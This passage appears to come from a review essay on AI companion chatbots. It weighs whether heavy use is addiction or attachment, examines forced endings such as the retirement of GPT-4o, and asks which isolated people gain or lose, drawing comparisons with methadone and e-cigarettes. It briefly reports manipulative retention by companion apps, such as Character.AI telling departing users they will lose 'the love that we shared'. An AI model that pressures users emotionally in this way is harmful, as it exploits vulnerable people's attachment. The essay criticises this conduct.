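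The other 137 entries mentioned no symptoms. Some were probably too short to include any, but people also call themselves addicted when they mean they do something a lot.

Shen and colleagues do not list tolerance as a symptom, but Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes a study of 318 posts by teenagers that found it, along with the other five signs. Increasingly long chats are weaker evidence of tolerance than a doctor's test for tolerance to a drug, because people also spend more time with someone as they grow fonder of them.

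### When attachment looks like addiction

A woman whose husband works on an oil rig might think about him constantly, phone him when she is upset, and feel low when the line is down. She would have three of the six signs of addiction, but nobody would call her an addict.

Attachment theory helps explain why reliance on an AI companion can look like addiction. In the theory, people want to stay close to the person they are attached to, turn to them in distress, suffer when separated from them, and use them as a secure base from which to explore the world. The first three resemble the preoccupation, change of mood and withdrawal seen in addiction. The fourth has no counterpart there, so the most useful question may be whether the companion serves as a secure base. It does if it gives a shy man the confidence to join a club, but addiction is a better description if he gives up the club to talk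 to it.

Some studies count attachment as a sign of addiction. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and replaced "tolerance", one of Griffiths's components of addiction, with "attachment to chatbot". In the teenagers' posts, according to Neuroscience News, preoccupation meant a deepening emotional attachment to chatbots in place of people. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those with better relationships with their chatbots showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. Good relationships with a chatbot may be addictive, or the survey may just have measured how much people cared about their chatbots.

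Failed attempts to stop are better evidence of addiction, though they too depend partly on the product. Character.AI warns users who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared". Someone who then decides to keep the account has failed to quit, but the company's wording may be as much to blame as any loss of control.

The questionnaires have similar problems. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven questionnaires, each backed by only a few studies. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 items on matters such as preoccupation, loss of control and impaired functioning. Its developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, but it covers ChatGPT use in general rather than companionship.

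Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that the name of a measure often did not match its content. One study of "reliance" actually measured emotional bonding, and one of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. Some papers equated dependence with addiction, while others distinguished between them. More than half of the studies sampled university students. We therefore can't use these studies' estimates of AI dependence to say how many companion users are dependent.

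Vasiliu ranks problematic use as the least severe condition, followed by dependence and then addiction. Dependence in this ranking includes problematic use, which involves distress or impaired functioning. But Vasiliu also says a dependent person may function normally, so the ranking does not separate dependence from harm.

### Is there a distinct addiction?

The most sceptical recent assessment is a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* that the team concluded the studies establish neither a distinct behavioural addiction nor attachment in the full psychological sense. The team describes a wide spectrum of involvement and argues that needing a chatbot for reassurance is not in itself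 a disorder. Use becomes problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm.

The records of the review's original search did not survive, so the team checked each source again and does not claim to have found every relevant study. The review also covered work only up to 2025, so it leaves out several of the studies described here. It is good evidence that researchers had not yet proved that chatbot addiction exists, but it does not rule it out.

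Shen and colleagues, who presented their study at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction (UBC, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026), argue that chatbot addiction exists and call it an emerging subtype of behavioural addiction. In reply to critics who doubt the harm, they point to users whose schoolwork, sleep or relationships had suffered. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. In their viewpoint article *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) also favour an addiction framework, partly because they think intensive use may contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. They propose the framework but do not test it.

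Gaming disorder is a precedent for calling reliance on a chatbot an addiction. The World Health Organization recognises the disorder when a person has lost control over gaming, gives it priority over other activities, and continues despite the damage, usually for a year. These core features don't include tolerance or withdrawal, so by similar criteria reliance on a chatbot could count as an addiction without resembling heroin addiction.

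These positions conflict less than they seem to. Some of the people on Reddit clearly have a serious problem, whatever it should be called. But Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction and kept only those whose writers said they were addicted, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. No one examined the writers to see whether depression, or compulsive internet use in general, would better explain their behaviour. Clinical interviews with a broad sample of companion users would help settle both questions.

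### Reliance, overreliance and relational harm

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, avoid the word "addiction" and distinguish how people rely on a companion from what happens as a result. They count reliance as overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy, for example because they leave important decisions to the companion. Relational harm is damage that arises within or through the relationship with the companion, such as growing distress, a deteriorating marriage or a shrinking circle of friends. Overreliance and relational harm can each occur without the other.

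This approach sets no limit on hours of use. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment for one person and the main way of coping for another. Researchers can define overreliance on AI for decisions as accepting a wrong answer. Comfort has no equivalent wrong answer, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for patterns of behaviour instead.

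One study examined 114 chat histories from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. It found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 72 histories (63.2%) and visible harm in 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 harmful histories were among the 72, five in six of those 72 would show no visible harm.

The 63.2% includes any history with even one message showing one of the behaviours, and only 9.8% of users' messages did, so most of these people may not have been overreliant. Harm may be more common than 10.5%, because a neglected friend appears in a transcript only if the user mentions one. Among the donors whose histories had usable dates, half had histories that covered less than about two and a half hours, far too little to show months of compulsive use.

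### When companies end the relationship

People who choose to quit a chatbot may be the ones who find quitting easiest. When a company removes a chatbot, all its users lose it at once, including those who would never have chosen to stop. These forced endings are therefore a natural test of withdrawal, and there have been at least four large ones.

| Ending | Reactions that researchers describe |
|---|---|
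| Replika removed erotic role-play (February 2023) | Grief, anger, and a sense that the companion had become a stranger |
| The Soulmate app closed (2023) | Grief, anxiety, sleep problems and online funerals |
| OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT (August 2025) | Mourning, feelings of betrayal, protest and irony |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Distress, which several users described as "absolute hell" |

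Vasiliu compares the reactions of Replika users to withdrawal and suggests that sexual content had strengthened the bond and raised the risk of compulsive use. But these users still had the app, and they had lost a familiar personality as well as an activity. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that many were upset because their companions now seemed "cold", "hollow" or "lobotomized".

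One way to tell withdrawal from grief is to see whether a replacement helps. Methadone works because another opioid relieves heroin withdrawal, but meeting another woman does not end a widower's grief. The loss of GPT-4o is the best case to examine, because its users immediately had a newer chatbot in the same app. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes many who rejected the newer one. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another regretted never getting to say goodbye. This looks more like grief than a craving for chatbots in general.

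The test is inconclusive. Some users rebuilt their companions on other services from saved conversations, perhaps to relieve a craving or to recover one particular companion. Others avoided all chatbots after losing theirs, which is hard to explain as craving. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) examined responses in the first 48 hours and found a large difference between Japanese- and English-speaking users, with some groups expressing loss much sooner than others. Two days is too short to show whether distress fades as drug withdrawal does or lasts as grief can.

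OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after the backlash, then announced that it would withdraw access for software developers in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The earlier restoration gave users reason to hope that protest would bring it back again. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to repair it. One user repeatedly restored a companion from archived conversations, but it kept failing. The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain."

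Losing a companion also differs from bereavement. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes the loss as sudden, total and simultaneous for all users, and notes that other people rarely recognise it as a real loss. Someone mourning a chatbot may be ridiculed where a widow would receive condolences. Not every ending is sudden, though, as Character.AI first limited teenagers to two hours a day.

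### How much the forum evidence can show

The evidence is too weak to support the claim in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* that these events are "clear empirical proof" that forced separation causes severe physiological and emotional disruption. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of the loss or alteration of companions, including some that dealt only with attachment beforehand or the fear of loss. Seven were qualitative, and the others used surveys, text mining or mixed methods. Reports of anxiety, depression and withdrawal came largely from what users wrote or told interviewers, not from clinical diagnosis. The review included only open-access papers, so it may have missed relevant studies.

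People who post about a loss are unlikely to be typical of those who experienced it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people lose a companion and 50 of them are devastated. If half of the devastated people post about it on a forum, but only 2% of the others do, the forum will have 25 devastated posters and 19 others. A researcher reading it would find that 57% of posters were devastated, although only 5% of users were.

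The number of posts can mislead too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to search five Reddit communities and found 86,551 posts that might be about the end of a relationship with an AI, more than 80% of them from the Character.AI community. They checked the model's choices on a sample of 500 posts and found that about four in ten of those it had selected were not about endings. They then read about 800 posts closely, which is enough to identify common reactions but not to estimate how many users had them.

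Forums may also miss people who were better off after losing a companion, because they have less reason to keep posting in a community about chatbots. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues report that some users spent more time with other people after the loss, as one would expect if the companion had been crowding out human contact.

Researchers could learn much more the next time a companion app closes if they measured users' sleep, mood, craving and human contact before the company announced the closure, then followed the same people for several months alongside users of an app that stayed open. Zhao and colleagues ran a trial in which they paid people to give up AI. It had a proper comparison group, but the participants used AI mainly for work.

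### What helps people stop

Shen and colleagues identified three types of self-described addiction, though they could not classify about a third of the entries.

Escapist role-play was the most common type, with 125 entries. These users became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, and some already had a habit of excessive daydreaming. Another 86 entries described a "pseudosocial companion", a chatbot the user was attached to as if to a real friend or partner. Loneliness was common in this group. The remaining type, the "epistemic rabbit hole", had 13 entries and involved people compulsively asking one question after another.

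Users reported whether a way of stopping had worked in only 79 entries. The most common approach was to cut down on use or delete the app, which 13 people found helpful and 15 did not. Among role-players, substituting a new hobby or a creative outlet, such as writing, drawing or role-play with other people, helped in 18 of 19 entries. One user recommended choosing hobbies that matched the characters, such as learning to cook if the character was a chef.

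Human contact, by contrast, helped in all four companion entries but in none of the three from role-players. If the type of addiction made no difference, this split would occur by chance about once in 35 times. That is suggestive, but the researchers compared several strategies across three types, which made a striking result by chance more likely. People who succeeded may also have been more willing to write about it. The result is still plausible, since making friends gives a lonely person what they lacked, while a role-player may already have had friends and wanted an invented world.

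A gentler chatbot might also serve as the substitute. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two sisterly characters and avoid the subject of love, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. This is the closest example here to giving methadone in place of heroin, but it is a single case with a short follow-up, and the psychiatrist's attention may have helped as much as the change of characters.

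### Designing a better ending

People who chose to end the relationship seemed to cope better than those who had the ending forced on them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe one user who set firm rules, including no last message and no replacement character, and credited the support of other people. Another left after a companion helped them realise they were transgender and gain the confidence to come out. Choosing to leave may make the ending easier because it removes doubt about what happened. But people who choose to leave also tend to do so when they are ready, so timing may explain the difference as much as control does.

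Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed screens for a companion that prepares users from the start for its ending. It appears as a cloud, which people already expect to disperse. After the user makes progress with other people, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests finishing. It then reviews the skills they have practised and holds a shared farewell with other users. These screens are illustrations for designers, and nobody has tested whether they reduce distress. A housebound user with no friends to contact might never make the progress that prompts the app to suggest finishing.

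*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* proposes that chatbots providing mental health support should withdraw it gradually. The chatbot would give a lot of help at first, then reply less often while the user took on more of the work. Users would know from the start that the support would end, receive repeated reminders as the end approached, and have some control over the pace. If a sudden closure were unavoidable, they would get an explanation, a summary of their progress and details of other support. The proposal also covers "zombie AI", a chatbot that remains available but changes so much that users no longer recognise it.

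The proposals differ on how final an ending should be. *AI-DICE* recommends letting users keep their conversations, partly for comfort and continuity. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* recommends briefly running the old and new models side by side so that users can transfer their attachment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want an unmistakable ending, because they saw people use archived conversations to revive a companion and then lose it again. Saved conversations and a period of overlap may suit someone moving to a safer companion, but they could make quitting harder for someone trying to give up companions altogether.

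### Gradual reduction or an abrupt stop

No trial appears to have compared gradually reducing the use of a companion with stopping at once. *AI-DICE* bases its case for a taper mainly on psychotherapy, where therapists often space out the final sessions, and says that tapering needs rigorous testing. Unlike a therapist, who can agree on an ending with the client, a company usually makes that decision alone.

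The surge in deaths after people leave methadone is a poor guide to what happens when people lose a companion, because chatbots carry no risk of overdose. Losing a companion could still endanger a suicidal person who confides in nothing else, because they would lose support. *AI-DICE* suggests a longer taper and earlier referral to human help for such people. The longer taper makes sense if the chatbot has been keeping them safe, but it prolongs the danger if the chatbot has been encouraging their despair. In that case, human help should come first.

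One useful lesson from the methadone trials is that a taper can fail even with plenty of support, as it did in the trial by Sees and colleagues, which compared it with continued treatment rather than an abrupt stop. A lonely person who loses a companion gradually is still lonely afterwards, and *AI-DICE* similarly suggests that continuing a helpful chatbot may be better than even a well-planned ending.

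A trial with people who want to give up an AI companion would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign half to stop at once and half to cut down over six weeks, then compare the groups six months after the start. With about 170 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 35% in the share who had gone back to their old habits. The results might not apply to people who lose a companion against their will. A company that already planned to retire a chatbot could study those people by withdrawing it at different speeds for randomly assigned groups of users.

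## Which isolated people stand to gain or lose?

An AI companion is most likely to help people who have no realistic way of getting human company, because it has little to displace. It is riskier for people who could find company but struggle to, such as a shy student. In a survey of older adults, the difference in loneliness between companion users and non-users was largest among those with few contacts, and users with few contacts also tended to be more dependent on the companion. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a particular person will gain or lose.

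### Out of reach or merely difficult

Suppose two people spend every evening talking to a chatbot. One is a bedridden woman who has outlived her friends, and the chatbot mostly replaces television. The other is a man who moved to a new city in the spring and dreads walking into a room of strangers. Without the chatbot, he might have spent one of those evenings at a climbing club. Zhao and colleagues found benefits when ChatGPT users gave up AI. He is more likely to see those benefits than she is, because she has few people to turn to instead.

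Fewer people are out of reach of human contact than it may seem. A housebound woman can't go to a café, but she may be able to phone or text, and first-year students in the University of British Columbia trial became less lonely by texting a stranger. It may be fairest to compare an AI companion for her with a weekly call from a volunteer, if anyone offers one where she lives.

### Loneliness as a signal

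Paul Bloom's New Yorker essay gives a reason to worry about AI companions for someone who has just moved to a new city. Bloom compares loneliness to hunger and thirst, which are unpleasant but push us to get what we need. Loneliness pushes people to seek company, and it can also prompt them to notice that they have been selfish or dull and to behave better. A companion that relieves loneliness removes some of the motivation to seek company. If it always takes the user's side, it also removes the prompt to behave better.

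Bloom makes an exception for people to whom loneliness is useless as a signal. Some very old people, and some with dementia, have no realistic prospect of more company however lonely they feel, so relieving their loneliness is simply a kindness.

One reply is that loneliness often makes people avoid others. The psychologists Louise Hawkley and John Cacioppo described how lonely people become more alert to signs of rejection and expect encounters to go badly, which can keep them lonely. Loneliness then resembles chronic pain, which continues after it has stopped being useful, and some relief might make it easier to approach people. This argument supports relief that leads to human contact, but it doesn't support talking to a chatbot every night for years.

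Another reply is that companions don't remove the signal for long. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the relief seemed to fade by the next day, and Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users wanted more social contact after one and two weeks. This is evidence that a companion doesn't quickly destroy the desire for company. But the timing of relief matters. If a chatbot eases a man's loneliness every evening, when his friends are free, feeling lonely again at breakfast may not lead him to phone them.

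Age is also a poor guide to who should qualify for Bloom's exception. Jiji Press' *4.5 Pct in Japan Constantly Feel Lonely* reports that 4.5% of people in a 2025 Japanese government survey often or constantly felt lonely, and that the share was higher among people in their 30s to 50s. Many lonely people of that age could still make friends, so Bloom's argument applies to a large share of the people who might want an AI companion, and his exception to a smaller group.

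### Older and housebound people

The most detailed evidence on older people comes from *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, China, in spring 2026. In the previous three months, 168 of them (39%) had used a chatbot for company or reassurance, or to share their feelings. The survey scored loneliness from 3 to 9 and each person's network of family and friends from 0 to 30.

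Companion users had smaller networks than non-users but were less lonely. The table shows average loneliness at three network sizes, adjusted for factors such as age, education, health and confidence with smartphones.

| Network score | Non-users | Companion users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

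Among non-users, people with smaller networks were much lonelier, but network size made little difference to loneliness among companion users. One would expect this if a companion made up for missing contacts.

Confounding by indication can't easily explain the result, because it would make users look lonelier than non-users. But other kinds of selection could. Users were better educated and more confident with phones, and the adjustment may not have captured all the related differences. Non-users included anyone who had tried a companion, found it useless and given up more than three months earlier. The difference at an average network size was about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of a single chat in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. Unless older people benefit far more than younger ones, selection probably accounts for much of the difference.

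The survey also measured users' emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. People scored higher if, for example, they felt unsettled when the app was unavailable or found it hard to limit their conversations. Each additional point was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher, even among people with similar networks who used the chatbot equally often. By a rough calculation, a user would need a dependence score of about 4.25 to be as lonely as a similar non-user. The average was 2.7, and probably few users scored as high as 4.25. Dependence may make people lonelier, or lonely people may become more dependent. How often people used the chatbot had no clear link with loneliness.

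These results may not apply to housebound people, because the researchers recruited participants at health centres and community activities, and only 71 had any limitation in everyday activities. About a quarter of users had help operating the app, so some had human company while using it, though excluding these users made the pattern slightly stronger. The main argument for offering companions to housebound people is therefore still that they lack alternatives.

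### People with dementia

Most research on artificial companions for dementia has used robots rather than chatbots. In a 2017 trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned 415 residents of Australian care homes to PARO (a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds), the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents paid more attention to the working robot and talked to it more. Their mood and agitation improved somewhat compared with usual care, but no more than with the switched-off seal. A simpler alternative also did about as well on the most important outcomes in the trial that compared Replika with word games.

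PARO does not talk, so the trial can't show what a chatbot would do. A chatbot could answer the same question 20 times without getting impatient, which few relatives can do. It could also play along if a woman asks when her dead husband will be home. She may not understand that she is talking to a machine, and if so, she can't consent to using it as other users can.

A chatbot is unlikely to stop a person with advanced dementia from looking for friends, but it might still displace human contact. Relatives might visit less if she seems content, and a care home might employ fewer staff. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow raised a similar worry about care robots in 2006. Researchers testing companions for dementia should therefore measure visits and staff time as well as the patient's mood.

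### Practice for people with social anxiety or autism

People who want company but find conversation frightening or confusing could use a chatbot to practise. The best evidence comes from Noora, a tutor rather than a companion, which gives autistic people a remark to respond to and then comments on whether their reply was empathetic. In a small randomised trial published in 2025, Lynn Koegel and colleagues at Stanford found that people who practised with Noora for four weeks improved more in later conversations with a person than a waiting-list group did.

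An ordinary companion is much less useful for practice. It rarely shows offence or boredom, so users don't learn which remarks put people off. Therapists commonly treat social anxiety by having patients face situations they fear, so that they learn rejection is less likely or more bearable than they expected. A chatbot that never rejects anyone can't teach this, and it makes the feared situations easier to avoid.

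*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports both effects in interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots by the age of 25. Participants said they had learned social skills and become more confident about waiting for a partner who would treat them well. But they also described losing interest in human partners, and compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit. Ten of the 16 were still in the relationship, and the researchers recruited mainly through online communities, so people who had practised with a chatbot and moved on were probably under-represented. The study did not focus on people with anxiety or autism.

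### After a death or a separation

Recently bereaved or separated people may need company badly for a while, but many will become less lonely with time. An AI companion could help them through the worst months, as a course of painkillers might. The danger is that they keep using it after the need has passed.

The Guangzhou survey included 76 people who had been bereaved in the past year. They were 0.86 points lonelier than similar people who had not been. Among companion users the difference was 1.13 points, though it should have been smaller if companions reduced the loneliness that follows a death. This estimate is very uncertain because only 32 bereaved people used a companion, so it doesn't show that companions made grief worse. It does suggest that bereaved users were still lonely, perhaps because they missed one particular person rather than company in general. Bereaved people were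 only slightly more likely than others to use a companion (42%, compared with 39%).

There is even less evidence on separated people. Folk and Dunn found that breakups did not predict greater chatbot use. No trial appears to have offered AI companions to recently bereaved or separated people and followed them as they recovered.

### Adolescents

Most adolescents see other young people every day, so even a lonely one usually has a better chance of making friends than an isolated adult. Adolescents are also still learning how to disagree with people and make up afterwards. They could therefore lose more than a housebound pensioner would if a companion took up their evenings.

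*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. The posts describe comfort, a chance to explore identity and practice for relationships, but also emotional dependence, problems at school and chatbots taking the place of people. Some users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. The researchers searched specifically for posts about attachment and distress, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. The users' ages are also uncertain, because the researchers relied on a language model to identify those aged 13 to 17.

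In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Chen and Hiniker cite, about one in five American high school students said that they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI.

AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, because the risks "far outweigh any potential benefits". This may be a sensible precaution, but there is almost no direct trial evidence for or against it, because most trials, including the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, exclude under-18s. The advice is hardest to defend for a teenager who has nobody safe to confide in, such as a gay boy with hostile parents in a small town. He may have much better prospects at 18 than at 15, so he needs support that lasts until then and does not make him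 less willing to look for people. Whatever minimum age the law sets, a helpline or an online group with human moderators would be a better first choice for him if he can reach one.

### Why surveys of lonely users disagree

A large survey of Japanese adults by Nakagomi and colleagues (2026) found that people who used AI companions had higher well-being, and this link was strongest among the loneliest. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, describe this result but report a more worrying one of their own.

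A survey of 666 adults in China, recruited from online communities of AI companion users, found that people who felt a companion met their psychological needs, such as connection, were more likely to depend on it in a problematic way, for example by failing to cut down or feeling anxious without it. The link was stronger among lonelier people. A difference of one standard deviation in how well the companion met their needs was associated with 0.41 standard deviations more dependence among lonelier users, compared with 0.23 among less lonely ones.

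This finding is fragile. The effect of loneliness was smaller and not statistically significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion apps, but much stronger among the other 83. The two measures also overlapped, since users reported whether they felt accepted by the companion for one and whether they felt it really understood them for the other.

Both results could be right, because a companion could give the loneliest people the most relief and, for that reason, be hardest for them to give up. The Guangzhou survey is also compatible with this, since users with smaller networks tended to be more dependent.

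Surveys also disagree because they compare different people. In Guangzhou, the researchers compared users with non-users. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 people, all regular users of companion chatbots, and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Social network size, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and problematic use did. A survey of this kind can't show whether people are better off having a companion, because it includes no non-users for comparison.

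Selection alone could make companions appear to help isolated people most. Suppose companions have no effect and, in an invented group of 100 isolated people, half are resourceful and have a loneliness score of 5, while the other half are withdrawn and have a score of 8. If 60% of the resourceful people and 20% of the withdrawn people use a companion, users average 5.75 and non-users average 7. Well-connected people probably differ less in loneliness, so the same selection would produce a smaller gap among them. If withdrawn people were more likely to use companions, companions would appear harmful instead.

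*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* tracked 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT in more social ways, such as asking it for advice, tended to be lonelier and have lower well-being, but this pattern did not appear in the changes over six months. Any harm may be brief, or lonelier people may have been more likely to use ChatGPT in this way. Folk and Dunn followed people for a year and found some signs of later harm, but on only one of their two measures.

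### Would companions widen social inequality?

In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in September 2026, Zhang Qiyang and two colleagues in Singapore argue that AI companions are most helpful to people who already have friends. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises the paper. They say people with strong relationships use a chatbot as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation, while isolated people use it as a substitute. Isolated people then get less practice with others and gradually lose social skills, which makes human company even harder to find. The paper builds this framework from earlier research and does not report a new trial.

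The idea has a precedent in research on internet use. In 2002, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported a "rich get richer" pattern, in which internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. But the harm they had reported among new internet users in 1998 had largely disappeared when they followed up the same households, which is a reason to be cautious about early conclusions.

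Good evidence supports the claim that isolated people are more likely to turn to AI companions. In Guangzhou, 56% of the 100 people with limited networks used one, compared with 34% of the rest. Zhang Yutong and colleagues found a modest tendency in the same direction in their Character.AI survey. In a 2024 study led by Bethanie Maples, 90% of the 1,006 students who used Replika were lonely.

The claim that isolated users do worse as a result has much less support. In Guangzhou, the gap in loneliness between people with small and large networks (network scores of 12 and 20) was 1.3 points among non-users but only 0.4 among companion users. At face value, this means companions reduced inequality in loneliness. The Japanese survey by Nakagomi and colleagues also suggests this, while the Character.AI survey found no clear difference. Some very lonely people may also gain a great deal. Thirty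 of the students in the Replika study said, without being asked, that the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide, though the study could not check what would have happened without the chatbot.

Zhang Qiyang and colleagues could reply that these surveys measure the wrong thing. They predict changes in human relationships over several years, and inequality in friendship could grow even while inequality in loneliness shrinks. A man who feels less lonely with a chatbot may stop looking for friends, while his more sociable neighbour uses one to help resolve a quarrel. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning companions to people with small and large social networks, then measuring their social skills and counting their contacts after a year or more, but no study described here has done so.

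Companion companies could also earn more from vulnerable users than from others. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, argues that companies benefit most from emotionally vulnerable people, including children and people who are grieving or isolated, because they are more likely to become attached and keep talking. This could be true even if isolated users gain on balance. Companies could check whether their lonelier customers spend more, but they have little reason to publish the result.

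### Can anyone tell in advance?

Before offering someone a companion, one would want to know how likely they are to find human company without it (*p* in the break-even rule), which existing contacts it might displace, and whether they hope to practise for human company or have given up on it. Thoughts of suicide or past trouble controlling other habits would each be a reason for caution.

Loneliness is a poor basis for deciding who should have an AI companion. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, its correlation with problematic dependence was only 0.19. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users become problematically dependent, and that loneliness and dependence scores both follow a bell curve. With that correlation, refusing companions to the loneliest 250 people would prevent only about 36 cases of dependence and leave about 64. It would also deny a companion to more than 200 people who would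 not have become dependent and who are among those with the most loneliness to relieve.

Cathy Fang, who led the month-long ChatGPT trial, told AI Frontiers that a later study could select people who are already severely lonely. Such a study would show whether companions help this group on average, which nobody knows yet. It would show who within the group benefits only if it were large enough to compare subgroups, such as people who want to practise socialising and people who have given up on it.

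The person's own judgement matters, but it may be wrong about the most important question, which is whether they could find human company. Lonely people tend to expect encounters to go badly, so they may underestimate their chances. Chicago commuters made a similar mistake in experiments that Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder published in 2014. They expected a journey to be less pleasant if they talked to a stranger, but those assigned to do so enjoyed it more. People may also find it hard to judge afterwards how a chatbot has affected their social lives. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* (Xiao, 2026) asked 843 young adults how far chatbots had displaced their offline social lives, which they could answer accurately only if they knew what they would otherwise have done.

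Prediction is easiest in extreme cases. It is fairly safe to assume that a bedridden patient with no surviving friends or family will not find much company on her own, and that a popular student will. Prediction is hardest for someone like the man in the new city, or a woman of 45 who has tried for years to make friends and failed. For them, the first few months of use may be a better guide than any questionnaire beforehand, particularly whether they see fewer people and how they cope when the app is down. Researchers have not yet tested whether these early signs predict who will be worse off a year later.

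## What conditions made substitution work, and do companion apps meet them?

Companion apps meet few of the conditions under which doctors supply methadone. E-cigarettes don't meet most of them either, yet they help smokers quit, so a substitute can work without clinical control. But vaping is very probably much less harmful than smoking, whereas nobody knows whether a year with an AI companion leaves an isolated person better off than a year without one. Some companion apps also pressure users who try to leave.

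### How doctors and shops supply the substitutes

A doctor who prescribes methadone first checks that the patient depends on opioids, then sets a dose and adjusts it. Pharmacists often watch the patient swallow it. Clinics test for other drugs and usually offer counselling. In maintenance treatment, they keep supplying methadone for as long as it helps. Some for-profit American clinics earn more the longer patients stay, but a doctor rarely gains from prescribing a higher dose.

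Nicotine is easier to get. Adults can buy patches and gum in a shop, with instructions on when to stop. People who buy e-cigarettes decide how much to vape and for how long, and manufacturers earn more when their customers vape more.

| Condition | Methadone | E-cigarettes | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful than what it replaces | Yes | Very probably | Unknown |
| Only for people with the problem | Yes | No, only an age limit | No, at most an age limit |
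| Control of the dose | Doctor | User | User, with some limits for minors |
| Monitoring | Regular | None | Companies hold the records but rarely have to act on them |
| Other support | Usually | Optional | Rare |
| Secure supply | Fairly secure | Secure | Companies can change or close the product |
| Supplier earns nothing from heavier use | Mostly | No | Depends on the business model |

### Which conditions mattered?

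The first condition matters most, because supervision can't make a switch worthwhile if the substitute does as much harm as the original. For methadone, dose control also matters, because too much can kill and too little doesn't work well. A 2003 Cochrane review led by Fabrizio Faggiano found that patients on 60 to 100 milligrams a day stayed in treatment longer and used less heroin than patients on lower doses. Supervision probably also protects people outside the clinic. John Strang and colleagues reported in 2010 that methadone deaths fell sharply, relative to the amount prescribed, as supervised dosing spread in Scotland and England, although other changes in those years may have contributed.

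Counselling seems to matter less. In a 2006 trial in Baltimore, Robert Schwartz and colleagues gave methadone with only emergency counselling to some of 319 heroin-dependent people who were waiting for treatment. After four months, 76% of those given methadone had entered a full treatment programme, compared with 21% of those who had kept waiting. The methadone group also used less heroin.

That trial also supports critics who say that strict rules keep people out of treatment. Someone who has to attend a clinic every morning may lose their job or never enrol. Even the safest programme doesn't help a person who stays on street heroin. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, US regulators let stable patients take home up to 28 days of methadone. Deaths involving methadone did not keep rising afterwards, although other overdose deaths did. The regulators made the change permanent in 2024.

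E-cigarettes are the clearest case of a substitute that helps people without a clinic's involvement. But teenagers who have never smoked can also get them, and a clinic would not have given those teenagers nicotine.

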